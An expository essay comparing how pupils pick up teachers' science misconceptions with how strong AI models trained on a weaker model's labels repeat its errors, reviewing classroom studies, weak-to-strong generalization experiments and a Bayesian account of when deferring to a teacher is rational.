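# Why capable learners copy their teachers' errors, and what this says about AI models trained by weaker supervisors

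## What does it mean for a learner to inherit a teacher's error?

A learner can come away from teaching with its teacher's wrong answers. Education researchers have long studied this in science classrooms, where a teacher may hold the same mistaken idea about the seasons as the children. Machine-learning researchers study a similar effect by training a capable AI model on a less capable model's answers and counting how many of the wrong ones it repeats. It is not at all clear that the same process causes both, and the answer depends heavily on what a matching wrong answer is evidence of.

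### A class and a model

The tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. When a hemisphere leans toward the Sun, the Sun climbs higher there, its light falls more directly and the days are longer. The Earth's distance from the Sun does not cause the seasons, and the Earth is closest to the Sun in the first week of January. According to *Understanding student weaknesses* (2013), a Harvard news article, as many as 95 percent of people wrongly think distance is the cause.

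Fulmer (2013), in *Constraints on Conceptual Change*, followed two American elementary teachers through a school year in which both taught a unit on the seasons. On a test before the year began, one of them, whom he calls Sharron, drew an egg-shaped orbit with the Earth nearer the Sun in summer, although she gave the Earth's axis as the cause of the seasons when asked directly. Thirteen of her pupils took tests in both September and May. In September, two correctly put the Earth nearer the Sun in the northern winter, and nine drew a roughly circular orbit, which is also correct. In May, all 13 put the Earth nearer in summer, and only two drew a circle. Yet most did not name distance as the cause of the seasons. Ten wrote about the Earth's spinning or rotation, which is also wrong and may be how nine-year-olds understood a remark about the axis.

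In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) had a small language model, OLMo2-1B, answer multiple-choice questions about science and everyday social situations. They then fine-tuned a much larger model from the same family, OLMo2-13B, on those answers (fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples). The small model averaged 43.1 percent across five test sets. The large one scored 73.8 before fine-tuning, 74.7 after training on the small model's answers, and 81.2 after training on correct ones. Copied errors may explain part of the 6.5-point gap between the two fine-tuned versions, but we can't tell how much from average scores.

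### The terms

A misconception is a wrong idea that someone holds with some confidence and that leads them to the same wrong answer across questions, unlike a slip or a gap in knowledge. In *Understanding Misconceptions*, an article for the American Federation of Teachers, Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert, who study science teaching, treat it as a sign of a misconception when at least half of the pupils who get a question wrong choose the same wrong option. When asked where the wax of a burning candle goes, 17 percent of pupils correctly answered that it turns into invisible gases, while 59 percent thought that it had all melted and dripped to the bottom. That option accounted for 71 percent of the wrong answers.

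The sign works for a group, but applying it to one person takes more than one question. In *Preservice Elementary Teachers' Conceptions of the Causes of Seasons*, Atwood and Atwood (1996) asked 49 trainee teachers to explain the seasons, first in writing and then, within two days, with model globes. Only one trainee gave a scientific account on each task, and the most common wrong answer on both was Earth's distance from the sun. But many trainees changed from one wrong explanation to another between the tasks, and Atwood and Atwood concluded that they may not have held these ideas firmly. Someone who blames distance one day and rotation the next probably has a gap in her knowledge and makes up an explanation when asked.

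Conceptual change is learning that revises an existing idea rather than adds a new fact. For example, a child might give up the belief that summer comes when the Earth is closest to the Sun. According to the account Fulmer takes from Posner and colleagues, she must first become dissatisfied with that belief.

The vocabulary on the training side comes largely from *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, an OpenAI study by Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023). A weak supervisor is a model or person whose answers, called weak labels, are used to train a more capable model, called the strong model. Clean labels are answers known to be correct. In the standard experiment, the researchers fine-tune a small model on clean labels, have it label a fresh set of questions, and fine-tune a large model on those labels. They also fine-tune a second copy of the large model on clean labels to see how well the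 large model could have done. Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the strong model does better than its supervisor, which Burns and colleagues saw in nearly every setting they tried. Papers in this field often call the two models "teacher" and "student", which makes the comparison with classrooms sound more settled than it is.

### Three sources of a matching error

A learner can give the same wrong answer as its teacher for different reasons. The error may be transmitted, meaning that the learner would not have made it without the teacher's signal. It may be shared, meaning that both make it for a common reason outside the teaching, and the teaching does not correct it. Or the learner may be deferring, giving the teacher's answer despite having knowledge that would have produced the right one. Three observations help to tell these cases apart.

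| Source | Test before teaching | Comparison group whose teacher lacks the error | Test with no reason to please the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmitted error | Error absent | Error absent | Error remains |
| Shared error | Error present | Error present, unless that teacher corrects it | Error remains |
| Deference | Error absent | Error absent | Right answer returns |

Shared errors are too common to prove transmission on their own. When the science teachers in Sadler and Sonnert's study got a misconception question wrong, most of them chose the wrong answer that was most popular with pupils. Language models that never trained on one another's answers also make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions and found that when two models both missed a question, they picked the same wrong option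 about 60 percent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a corresponding figure of 87 percent on a legal benchmark. Some of this agreement may come from faulty answer keys, which would mark good models wrong for giving the same correct answer.

Testing pupils before teaching them shows which errors they already had. After Sharron's lessons, all 13 of her pupils thought the Earth was nearer the Sun in summer, but only two had answered that question correctly in September. Her lessons could therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one for at most two pupils, since the other eleven had already given a wrong answer or none. The evidence that she passed on an error is stronger for the shape of the orbit, where at least seven pupils changed their answer from a circle.

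The second teacher in the study, Martha, knew that the Earth is nearer the Sun in winter. All 18 of her pupils thought the opposite in September, and four had it right by May. Her class is the natural comparison for Sharron's, but Martha could correct the error as well as avoid teaching it. If her class ends up ahead, Sharron may have passed on the error or only failed to remove it. A third class with no lessons on the seasons would help to tell which, but Fulmer didn't have one. He had only two teachers, of different grades, and he did not watch them teach. Martha also made her own mistake, drawing the orbit as an oval with the Sun at its exact centre, but the number of circular orbits her pupils drew rose from eight to eleven.

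Researchers can tell whether a model inherited an error from its teacher much more easily than a school can with a child, because they can copy the model. They can leave one copy of the strong model untouched, train a second on weak labels and a third on clean labels, and give all three the same questions. If the untouched copy already makes an error, the weak labels did not introduce it.

Deference is harder to detect. A pupil who defers may have answered correctly in September and would have continued to do so under another teacher, so neither of the first two checks can distinguish her from a pupil who now believes the wrong answer. Sharron gave her class the May test herself, and a pupil who had worked out what she wanted had some reason to write it down. Atwood and Atwood took more care, telling their trainees that the answers would not affect grades and responding to any clear answer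 in the interviews, right or wrong, with a neutral "Okay" or "I see". Testing pupils again later can also help. Kikas (1998), in *The Impact of Teaching on Students' Definitions and Explanations of Astronomical Phenomena*, interviewed 20 pupils two months after their lessons, when they could repeat the scientific explanations, and again four years later, when they could offer only everyday, inaccurate ones. The explanations they lost were correct, and forgetting may account for much of the change, but pupils could hold a wrong explanation just as weakly.

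It is less clear what "pleasing the teacher" means for a model. Fine-tuning adjusts the model so that its answers fit the labels, and there is no later point at which the supervisor is absent. The nearest equivalent to that absence is probably a test of the same knowledge in a form the weak labels never covered, such as one step in a larger problem, to see whether the right answer reappears. Burns and colleagues distinguish honesty, which is whether a model reports what it believes, from truthfulness, which is whether the report is true. In those terms, deference is a failure of honesty, but a model that believes its supervisor's error can repeat it honestly.

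### Counting copied errors

Two-choice questions make the measures easy to follow, and they are common in this research. For example, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses them throughout. Suppose the weak supervisor answers 100 such questions and gets 70 right. After training on the supervisor's labels, the strong model gives the same answer as the supervisor on 68 of those 70 and on 12 of the 30 the supervisor got wrong.

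| | Supervisor right (70) | Supervisor wrong (30) |
|---|---|---|
| Model gives the same answer | 68, both right | 12, both wrong |
| Model gives the other answer | 2, model wrong | 18, model right |

Each question has only two possible answers, so the model is right whenever it disagrees with a wrong label. Its accuracy is 68 + 18 = 86 percent. Agreement, the share of all questions on which the model and the supervisor give the same answer, is 68 + 12 = 80 percent. Agreement on errors is the same measure for only the questions the supervisor gets wrong, and is 12/30, or 40 percent.

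Burns and colleagues treat agreement above the supervisor's accuracy as a sign that the model imitates some of the supervisor's errors. If the supervisor is right on 70 of 100 questions and the model gives the same answer on 80, at least ten of the matching answers must be wrong. But the model may have made those errors without copying them. Matching 12 of the supervisor's 30 errors, or 40 percent, is hard to interpret alone, because a model that guessed at random between two answers on those 30 questions would match about 15. Suppose a copy of the model trained on clean labels also misses seven of the 30. Then clean labels would have prevented at least five of the 12 matching errors, and an untouched copy can show which of these the model was already making before training.

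(The 60 percent that Kim and colleagues report is a different measure. They count only questions that both models miss. Here that would give 12 out of 12, since two wrong answers to a two-choice question are always the same.)

The usual summary score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. It is the trained model's score minus the supervisor's, divided by the score after training on clean labels minus the supervisor's. If clean labels would have brought the model to 90,

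PGR = (86 − 70) / (90 − 70) = 16/20 = 0.8.

A model that imitated the supervisor completely would match it on all 100 questions. Its agreement on errors would be 100 percent, its accuracy 70 percent, and its PGR (70 − 70)/20 = 0. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated the experiment with openly available models, notes that, oddly, a strong model can do too well at the task it is trained on. Complete imitation is the extreme case. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) builds on a theory in which a strong model copies the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest.

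Between the extremes, PGR is a poor guide to how much a model copies its supervisor's errors. A model that matched 60 of the supervisor's right answers and only 4 of its wrong ones would also score 60 + 26 = 86, with the same PGR of 0.8, but its agreement on errors would be 13 percent. PGR also doesn't account for the strong model's accuracy before fine-tuning. By the formula above, OLMo2-13B has a PGR of 0.83 after training on its small relative's labels, but its PGR is already 0.81 with no fine-tuning. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure the gain over the model before fine-tuning, and on their scale the weak labels recovered 12 percent of what clean labels would have added.

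### Why it matters for oversight

People may soon have to train and judge AI systems on tasks where their own answers are often wrong. Burns and colleagues give the example of a model that writes a million lines of complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably assess. In their experiments, as in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a weak model stands in for the human supervisor.

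In physics, AI models have partly reached the point where their supervisors are weaker than they are. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists re-examined answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. On three benchmarks with questions from public sources, they traced 148 of 152 cases to a faulty question, reference answer or marking, and four to the model. Many of the 148 were marking failures, such as software that rejected an equivalent form of the right expression, so the count overstates how often the physicists who wrote the keys got the physics wrong. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 50 unpublished research problems from across theoretical physics, and the best system got 98 percent of the final answers right. The researchers doubt that any one physicist has the expertise to attempt more than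 a fraction of these problems, so a physicist who had to label all 50 alone would be a weak supervisor.

An overseer's options for dealing with a matching error depend on its source. Better labels would prevent a transmitted error. If the model is deferring, it still has the right answer, and asking differently might bring it out. Shared errors are harder to deal with, because an overseer who checks the model's answer against her own finds that they agree. Asking another model may not help much either. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable.

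## Do pupils really acquire their teachers' misconceptions?

Teachers hold many of the misconceptions they are supposed to correct. In a group of Oklahoma biology teachers, 40 percent agreed that "survival of the fittest" basically means that only the strong survive, as did 63 percent of their pupils before the course began. Elementary teachers have wrong ideas about gravity, magnetism, gases and temperature that resemble children's. It seems natural that pupils would pick up such ideas from their teachers, but testing this takes many more classes than the two Fulmer followed, including some whose teachers hold a given misconception and some whose don't.

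The Oklahoma figures come from Yates and Marek (2014), *Teachers teaching misconceptions*. The data are much less conclusive than the title suggests.

### Wrong answers before and after a biology course

Yates and Marek recruited 35 teachers at 32 public high schools and 536 pupils, from one introductory biology class per teacher. Teachers and pupils answered the same anonymous survey of 23 statements related to evolution, some true and some false. They could agree or disagree, strongly or somewhat, or say they were undecided or had never heard of the idea. Agreeing with a false statement or disagreeing with a true one counted as a misconception, even if the answer was only "somewhat". This standard is loose, so some of these misconceptions were probably guesses.

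The pupils took the survey in the first week of the course and again either after their lessons on evolution or at the end of the course. The average number of misconceptions per pupil rose from 8.98 to 9.46. Of the 536 pupils, 259 finished with more misconceptions than they started with, and 216 finished with fewer. The pupils also rated their own knowledge of evolution more highly than before. Yates and Marek conclude that the average pupil left the course more confident and less competent.

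But the pupils also gave more right answers. "Undecided" answers fell by almost half, and right answers increased more than wrong ones did.

| Answers per pupil, out of 23 | Before the course | After |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 9.96 | 11.27 |
| Misconception | 8.98 | 9.46 |
| Undecided | 3.92 | 2.15 |
| No answer | 0.14 | 0.12 |

(The first and last rows are calculated by subtraction from the totals that Yates and Marek give.) Among the answers in which a pupil took a side, 47 percent were wrong before the course and 46 percent after it. Pupils became much more likely to take a side, and very slightly better at choosing the right one. One false statement was that the second law of thermodynamics prevents complex life forms from evolving from simpler ones. For this statement, the share of undecided pupils fell from 45 to 26 percent, while the share who wrongly agreed rose from about 21 to 29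 percent and the share who rightly disagreed rose from 34 to 45 percent.

It is also hard to say whether the lessons caused the extra wrong answers. Pupils hear about evolution from parents, churches, films and other classes, and the study had no control group of pupils who went without the lessons. The closest substitute was a class whose teacher reported spending no hours on evolution. Its 17 pupils finished with an average of 1.0 fewer misconceptions than they started with, the best result in the study. However, individual pupils' changes varied widely (the standard deviation was 2.98), so the average for 17 pupils has a standard error of about 0.7, and one class may differ from the others in many ways besides its lessons.

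### Did pupils pick up their own teacher's errors?

If teachers pass on their misconceptions, each misconception should spread most in the classes of teachers who hold it. Yates and Marek could check this for 22 of the 23 statements. The exception was the false statement that parents pass on only beneficial traits to their offspring, which none of the 35 teachers believed. About 30 percent of pupils believed it before the course and 32 percent after, so a misconception can persist through a year of biology even when the teacher doesn't hold it.

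On ten of the other 22 statements, the misconception spread more, or shrank less, among pupils whose teachers held it than among pupils whose teachers had the right idea. On another ten the reverse was true, and on two there was no difference. This even split is what one would expect if teachers' misconceptions had no effect.

Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and they point in opposite directions. Just five teachers believed the false statement that a scientific theory is a "best guess" or "hunch". The share of their pupils who believed it fell by 19 percentage points, compared with 1 point among other pupils. Twelve teachers disagreed with the true statement that a large amount of evidence supports evolution. The share of their pupils who also disagreed rose by 22 points, while it fell by 1 point among pupils whose teachers agreed.

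With 22 tests at the usual 5 percent threshold, chance alone would produce about one significant result. The "hunch" result, with a p-value of 0.04, could easily be that one. The result on the evidence for evolution is much stronger. Its p-value of 0.0001 is well below the threshold of about 0.002 (0.05/22) set by a common correction for 22 tests.

Yet that p-value is calculated as if every pupil were an independent piece of evidence, when pupils in the same class share a teacher, a school and a town. The usual correction divides the test statistic by the square root of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the average class size (about 15 here) and ρ is the share of the variation that lies between classes. Yates and Marek do not give ρ, but if it were 0.1, the statistic would fall from 3.96 to about 2.5, which is no longer significant after correcting for 22 tests.

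Even so, this is probably the study's best candidate for transmission. Few 15-year-olds can judge how much evidence supports evolution, so they may rely heavily on what their teacher says. The survey was also anonymous, which gave pupils less reason to write what the teacher wanted to read. But a teacher who doubts the evidence may also work in a town where many parents doubt it, and pupils may have heard more from those parents once the subject came up at school.

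The results for whole surveys support the title only a little better. Pupils of the 18 teachers with the best scores gained 0.20 misconceptions on average, and pupils of the other 17 gained 0.82. This difference just reaches significance before any correction for classes. The number of misconceptions a teacher held explained 2.9 percent of the variance in pupils' scores at the end of the course, and even some of that may reflect initial differences between classes, which the calculation does not adjust for.

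Yates and Marek also point to two classes in which the pupils' average score was higher than their teacher's before any lessons. They say this leaves little doubt that teachers may be a source of misconceptions, or at least reinforce existing ones. But scores from before the lessons can't show whether either teacher did harm, though a teacher who knows less than the class certainly could.

### Wrong answers that teachers and pupils both prefer

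A larger study compared teachers' answers with those of their own pupils. *The Influence of Teachers' Knowledge on Student Learning* (Sadler, Sonnert and colleagues, 2013), which included the question about candle wax, followed 9,556 pupils of 181 middle-school physical science teachers through a school year. The pupils answered the same 20 multiple-choice questions several times. Their teachers also answered the questions and predicted which wrong answer pupils would choose most often.

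Twelve of the questions had a strong misconception, meaning that a single wrong answer made up at least half of the pupils' wrong answers. Teachers answered these questions correctly 82.5 percent of the time, and when they were wrong, they mostly chose that same wrong answer.

This suggests that teachers and pupils share common misconceptions. The wrong answers pupils chose most often were ideas that earlier research had found to be widespread, and a teacher who believes that candle wax only melts and drips may well have believed it since childhood. Even if such a teacher had no influence on the class, about 71 percent of the pupils' wrong answers to the candle question would still match the teacher's.

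Teachers' knowledge did matter for how much pupils learned. On the eight questions without a strong misconception, pupils made high gains when the teacher knew the answer. On the other twelve, pupils made medium gains if the teacher knew the answer and also predicted the pupils' most common wrong answer. According to Sadler and Sonnert's AFT article, pupils made low gains both when the teacher knew only the right answer and when the teacher didn't know it. This counts against the idea that teachers spread their misconceptions, because pupils taught the misconception should gain clearly less than pupils whose teacher taught the right answer without anticipating the wrong one.

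Gains also varied with pupils' reading and mathematics scores. The tests included two reading and two mathematics questions, and 73 percent of pupils got at least half of these right. These pupils made moderate gains in science even when their teacher knew neither the answer nor the likely mistake. Sadler and Sonnert suggest that they may have learned from textbooks, homework or discussions with classmates. The other 27 percent improved on questions without a strong misconception only if their teacher knew the answer. They made no significant gain on questions with a strong misconception, whatever their teacher knew. Some of them may not have tried, since the test had no consequences for them. A teacher's ignorance seems to limit pupils most when they have no other good way to learn the material.

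### Right answers that pupils lose

Chen and colleagues (2020), in *The Impact of High School Life Science Teachers' Subject Matter Knowledge*, used the same approach in high-school biology, with 29 questions, 2,749 pupils and 78 or 79 teachers (the paper gives both numbers). They measured misconception strength on a continuous scale instead of sorting questions into two groups. A question's misconception strength is the share of pupils who chose the most popular wrong answer, among all those who answered wrongly.

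One question, for example, asks about the nucleus of a cell. In a trial of the questions, 68 percent of pupils correctly answered that it contains DNA, and 17 percent answered that it lies in the centre. The remaining three options drew 9, 3 and 2 percent. The misconception strength is therefore

17 / (17 + 9 + 3 + 2) = 17/31 ≈ 0.55.

The paper gives 0.53, perhaps because it uses unrounded percentages. If pupils who were wrong chose randomly among the four wrong options, the strength would be about 0.25. Across the 29 questions, the strength ranged from about 0.3 to 0.9.

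Chen and colleagues then asked how likely a pupil was to answer a question correctly in the spring, given what the teacher knew about that question and whether the pupil had got it right in the autumn.

| What the teacher knew about the question | Share of cases | Odds ratio for a right answer in spring | Right answers from autumn that pupils lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not the right answer | 6% | 1 (baseline) | about 30% |
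| The right answer only | 46% | 1.19 | about 20% |
| The right answer and the pupils' likely mistake | 47% | 1.30 | about 20% |

The published results table appears to swap the two odds ratios, so the values here are calculated from the coefficients beside them: *e*^0.178 = 1.19 and *e*^0.261 = 1.30. Both effects are small. If half of a class would answer correctly under a teacher who didn't know the answer, these ratios correspond to 54 and 56 percent answering correctly.

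The differences were larger where the misconception was strong. At the top of the strength scale, pupils whose teachers knew both the answer and the likely mistake were 10 percentage points more likely to be right than pupils whose teachers knew only the answer, and 20 points more likely than pupils whose teachers didn't know the answer. At a strength of 0.4, knowing the likely mistake made no detectable difference, and pupils in both groups whose teachers knew the answer were about 8 points more likely to be right than pupils whose teachers didn't.

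Chen and colleagues suggest that teachers pass their misconceptions on to pupils. They argue that teachers who miss a question with a strong misconception probably hold that misconception and are likely to teach it with confidence, sometimes undoing what a pupil already knew. They call this explanation a conjecture, and they did not observe any lessons.

Some of the results fit the idea that pupils acquire their teachers' misconceptions. Pupils lost more of their right answers when the teacher didn't know the answer, and stronger misconceptions did the most damage in those classes. But as misconceptions became stronger, the advantage of having a teacher who knew only the right answer, rather than one who didn't know it, grew from about 8 points to about 10. If teachers were spreading popular misconceptions to any significant extent, one would expect this advantage to grow more.

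Even pupils whose teachers knew the answer lost about a fifth of the right answers they had given in the autumn. Many of these were presumably lucky guesses, since a pupil who guesses among five options is right one time in five and will usually guess wrong the next time. Pupils whose teachers didn't know the answer lost 10 points more. Only this difference could come from misteaching, and some of it could come from not teaching the idea well enough to confirm a pupil's half-formed right answer. The analysis scored every answer as right or wrong, so it can't show whether pupils who lost a right answer switched to their teacher's wrong one.

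Question difficulty is another possible cause of the 10 points. Teachers presumably miss harder questions more often, and pupils may lose their understanding of harder ideas whoever teaches them. The statistical model allows for misconception strength and for each pupil's earlier answer, but it has no separate term for each question's difficulty. Chen and colleagues warn that the study was correlational and that they could not assign pupils to teachers at random.

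### Knowing what pupils will get wrong

In both studies, pupils learned more about ideas with a popular misconception when their teacher could predict that misconception. The studies share a method and several researchers, so they are not fully independent, but they cover different subjects and age groups.

One explanation is that a teacher who expects a mistake can plan a lesson around it, for instance by stating the wrong idea and explaining why it fails (refutation teaching). Chen and colleagues mention a simpler explanation, that a pupil who has learned only that the tempting option is wrong will guess correctly among the remaining four 25 percent of the time instead of 20. Teachers who listen closely to pupils may also both predict their mistakes and teach better in general. Sadler and Sonnert found that years of experience did not account for their result. They also found that a teacher's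 firm grasp of one topic, such as electrical circuits, did little for pupils' learning of another, such as chemical reactions, which counts somewhat against general teaching skill as the explanation.

The measure is rough because teachers can predict correctly by luck. A teacher who guessed among four wrong options would pick the most popular one 25 percent of the time. Sadler and Sonnert's teachers were right 43 percent of the time on questions with a strong misconception. Chen and colleagues report an average of 31 percent across all their questions, although the shares in the table above imply about 47 percent. Where no wrong answer stands out, a correct prediction is mostly luck, which could partly explain why predicting correctly made no difference for weak misconceptions.

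Teachers do not seem to pick up this knowledge easily. Chen and colleagues cite a large national survey of training programmes in which learning basic science concepts was almost the only training activity that improved it. An extra year of teaching improved it by less than 1 percent of a standard deviation.

### What happens when teachers learn more

A randomised trial can avoid most of these problems. If researchers randomly choose which teachers to train in their subject, and the pupils of the trained teachers then learn more than other pupils, the difference is unlikely to come from which pupils those teachers happened to have.

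*Cognitive-Science Interventions Improved Middle School Science Learning* (Kramer, Scull and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of this kind with 89 schools, 253 teachers and 20,591 pupils. The researchers randomly assigned schools to three groups. Teachers in the first learned more of the science they were about to teach. Teachers in the second learned to use three techniques from cognitive science: comparing contrasting cases, reasoning with diagrams, and spacing tests out over time. Teachers in the third carried on as usual. For each unit of the course, teachers in the first two groups had 18 hours of instruction and 16 hours of group support.

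The techniques raised pupils' scores by about 0.16 standard deviations compared with the usual teaching, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to the 56th percentile. The content training had no detectable effect on pupils or on the teachers' own knowledge, although the researchers tested too few teachers to be sure about the teachers' knowledge. Because the teachers may not have become better informed, the trial provides little evidence about whether better-informed teachers produce better-informed pupils. *Curriculum‐based teacher professional development in middle school science*, by Porter, Massey and colleagues, describes a similar comparison in 90 schools that used a traditional textbook. According to Kramer and colleagues, the content training had no effect on pupils' learning there either.

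A trial in mathematics did change what teachers knew. Garet, Heppen and colleagues (2016), in *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge*, randomly assigned more than 200 fourth-grade teachers in five American states to intensive training or a comparison group. The training began with an 80-hour summer workshop and continued with 13 hours of coaching and meetings about pupils' work. Education Week (2016) puts the trained teachers' advantage in knowledge at 7 points. Yet Northern, in *The effects of good teacher professional development on student achievement*, notes that their pupils did no better on state tests or on a test the researchers gave. What Works Clearinghouse's review of *Focusing on Mathematical Knowledge* (2026), which covers results for 3,677 pupils, gives the trial the highest rating for rigour, partly because few schools or pupils dropped out.

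This is the clearest evidence that teachers can learn more of their subject without their pupils learning more. It is weaker evidence about misconceptions. The workshop covered mathematics from kindergarten to eighth grade, so much of what the teachers learned may never have come up in a fourth-grade lesson, and they may have started with few misconceptions about fourth-grade mathematics.

One trial does report large gains. WestEd's *Moving the Needle on Middle School Student Achievement in Science* describes a study of 70 teachers at 62 schools around Phoenix, Arizona, in which a control group had to wait two years for the training courses. Trained teachers knew more physical science, and by the end of the study their pupils were ahead by nearly six months of learning in a nine-month school year. The effect is remarkable, but the source is a short brief by the organisation that runs the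 courses. The courses also aimed to improve teaching skills, so even if the whole gain is real, teachers' knowledge of science may account for only part of it.

*The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement* (Metzler and Woessmann, 2010) isolates the effect of subject knowledge without a trial. In many Peruvian primary schools, one teacher takes a sixth-grade class for two subjects, and both pupils and teachers had taken tests in each. If subject knowledge matters, pupils should tend to do better in the subject their teacher knows better. Comparing the same pupil's two scores under the same teacher cancels out the pupil's general ability and the teacher's general skill. A one-standard-deviation increase in a teacher's knowledge of a subject raised pupils' scores in it by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

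This is better evidence that teachers' knowledge affects pupils' learning than a simple correlation would be. But a pupil's score can fall because the teacher taught something false or because the teacher left something out, and a total score does not show which. The trials have the same limitation.

### How much of this is transmission?

There is fairly good evidence that pupils tend to learn less of the material their teachers don't know, although training the teachers often fails to help. Studies have not established that pupils commonly acquire their teachers' misconceptions.

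Chen and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how often a teacher could replace a pupil's right answer with a wrong one. Teachers didn't know the answer in 6 percent of cases, pupils had started with the right answer about 56 percent of the time, and they lost it about 10 points more often than under other teachers. If misteaching caused all of that extra loss, it would account for

0.06 × 0.56 × 0.10 ≈ 0.003,

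or about one answer in 300. The number would be higher in a subject that teachers know less well. It also leaves out pupils who had no opinion in the autumn and adopted the teacher's error, as some of the undecided pupils in Oklahoma may have done.

Most of the real transmission may well occur among those pupils. The two most likely cases so far are the Oklahoma pupils' view of the evidence for evolution and the egg-shaped orbits that Sharron's class drew. In both cases the misconception is about something pupils cannot see for themselves and have probably thought little about, so they have few reasons of their own to doubt the teacher. To test this properly, researchers would have to control what the teacher says, as they do in laboratory studies of copying, because no school would assign children at random to a teacher who is wrong.

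## Why would a learner who could know better copy the teacher?

In laboratory studies, children and adults often copy mistakes they could have avoided. Some of this copying is sensible, because a learner who disagrees with a teacher has to consider which of them is more likely to be wrong.

### When deferring is the better bet

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, A and B. A learner is 80 percent sure of A, and then the teacher says B. Let *r* be the teacher's reliability, meaning the learner's estimate of how often the teacher is right about questions like this one. If B is right, the teacher says B with probability *r*. If A is right, the teacher says B only by mistake, with probability 1 − *r*. By Bayes' theorem,

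odds on B afterwards = odds on B beforehand × *r*/(1 − *r*).

The learner's odds on B were 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 before the teacher spoke. If she thinks the teacher's reliability, *r*, is 0.9, the odds become 0.25 × 9 = 2.25, a probability of about 69 percent, and she should switch to B. If she thinks *r* is 0.7, the odds become 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58, a probability of about 37 percent, and she should keep A with less confidence. The break-even point is where the teacher's reliability equals the learner's own confidence in A, here 80 percent.

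A learner who follows this rule will sometimes give up a right answer. When *r* is 0.9, A is right 31 percent of the time, but a learner who kept A would be wrong the other 69 percent.

In this rule, *r* must be the teacher's reliability on this kind of question, which may be very different from her overall record. Suppose a teacher gets 90 out of 100 questions right, including all 80 ordinary ones but only ten of the 20 that have a tempting wrong answer. On those 20, *r* is 0.5 and *r*/(1 − *r*) is 1, so her answer shouldn't change anyone's mind. A learner who knows only the overall record will raise the probability of B from 20 to 69 percent, when it should have stayed at 20. If *r* were 0.3, the teacher's answer would be evidence against B, and the probability of B would fall to about 10 percent.

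Learners rarely know *r* in this detail, because spotting that a question has a tempting wrong answer takes much the same knowledge as answering it. When Oklahoma teachers misunderstood "survival of the fittest", their pupils had little way of knowing that the teachers were unreliable on this point. Deferring to the teacher by default still works well for most questions, because teachers usually know the answer, as they did in Chen and colleagues' biology classes.

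The formula also assumes that the learner and the teacher err independently, which is false when they share misconceptions. On a set of 100 questions, the learner might get 20 wrong and the teacher 10. The table compares independent errors with a case in which 8 of the teacher's 10 errors are on questions the learner also misses.

| | Independent errors | Mostly shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72 | 78 |
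| Both wrong | 2 | 8 |
| Only the teacher right | 18 | 12 |
| Only the learner right | 8 | 2 |
| Chance that they are right when they agree | 97% | 91% |
| Chance that the teacher is right when they disagree | 69% | 86% |

A pupil who shares many of her teacher's misconceptions has more reason to defer when they disagree. Her main mistake will be trusting their agreement too much.

### How children judge a teacher's reliability

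Young children keep some track of who is reliable. *Preschoolers Mistrust Ignorant and Inaccurate Speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. In one, children watched two speakers name familiar objects, one correctly and the other wrongly. The speakers then gave conflicting names for an object the children had never seen. Four-year-olds preferred to ask the accurate speaker and to accept her answer. Three-year-olds did not reliably do this, although in another experiment they preferred a speaker who knew the names of things to one who admitted that she didn't.

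Judging speakers by their accuracy protects children only from teachers whose errors they can catch. The children in the first experiment already knew what the familiar objects were called, so they could tell whether the speakers named them correctly. A science teacher who is right about everything her pupils can check but wrong about the Earth's orbit would pass the same test.

When children can't check what they're shown, they seem to rely on rough signs of knowledge, such as age. *'Over-imitation'*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, describes an experiment by Wood and colleagues in which five-year-olds watched videos of an adult or a child opening a box with some useless steps. The person in the video claimed either to know how the box worked or not to know. Children copied more of the useless steps from adults, but whether the person claimed to know made no significant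 difference. Relying on age is reasonable because adults usually know more than children, but it leads children to trust an ignorant adult too much.

### What a learner infers from a teacher's silence

So far the teacher has only stated an answer. Teachers also choose what to show, and learners can draw conclusions from the choice. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe this with two linked equations. In them, *h* is a hypothesis that the teacher may be trying to convey and *d* is the set of examples that she shows:

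P_learner(*h* | *d*) ∝ P_teacher(*d* | *h*) × P(*h*)

P_teacher(*d* | *h*) ∝ P_learner(*h* | *d*)^α

In the first equation, the learner combines her prior belief, P(*h*), with how likely a teacher would be to choose these examples if *h* were true. In the second, the teacher favours examples that will lead the learner to the truth. The number α sets how strongly the teacher favours them. At zero, the teacher picks at random among true examples, and Shafto and colleagues use 1 throughout. Each equation depends on the other, so one solves them by starting with a simple guess about the teacher and alternating between the equations until the answers stop changing.

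For example, suppose a learner thinks there is an even chance that a toy lights up. If somebody accidentally knocks the toy and it squeaks, she learns nothing about the light. Now suppose a teacher deliberately shows her the squeak and then stops. If the toy has no light, the teacher could only have shown the squeak. If it has one, the teacher could have shown the squeak alone or both functions. A learner who assumes the teacher would choose between these at random should now think the chance of no light is 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds, up from one half.

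But a helpful teacher would anticipate this. If there is a light, a learner shown only the squeak gives the light a probability of 1/3, while a learner shown both is certain of it. A teacher who chooses between these demonstrations in proportion to those probabilities shows only the squeak with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1) = 1/4. A learner who expects this and sees only the squeak therefore raises her probability that there is no light to 1/(1 + 1/4) = 4/5. Repeating this reasoning raises it to 6/7, then 8/9, and eventually close to certainty.

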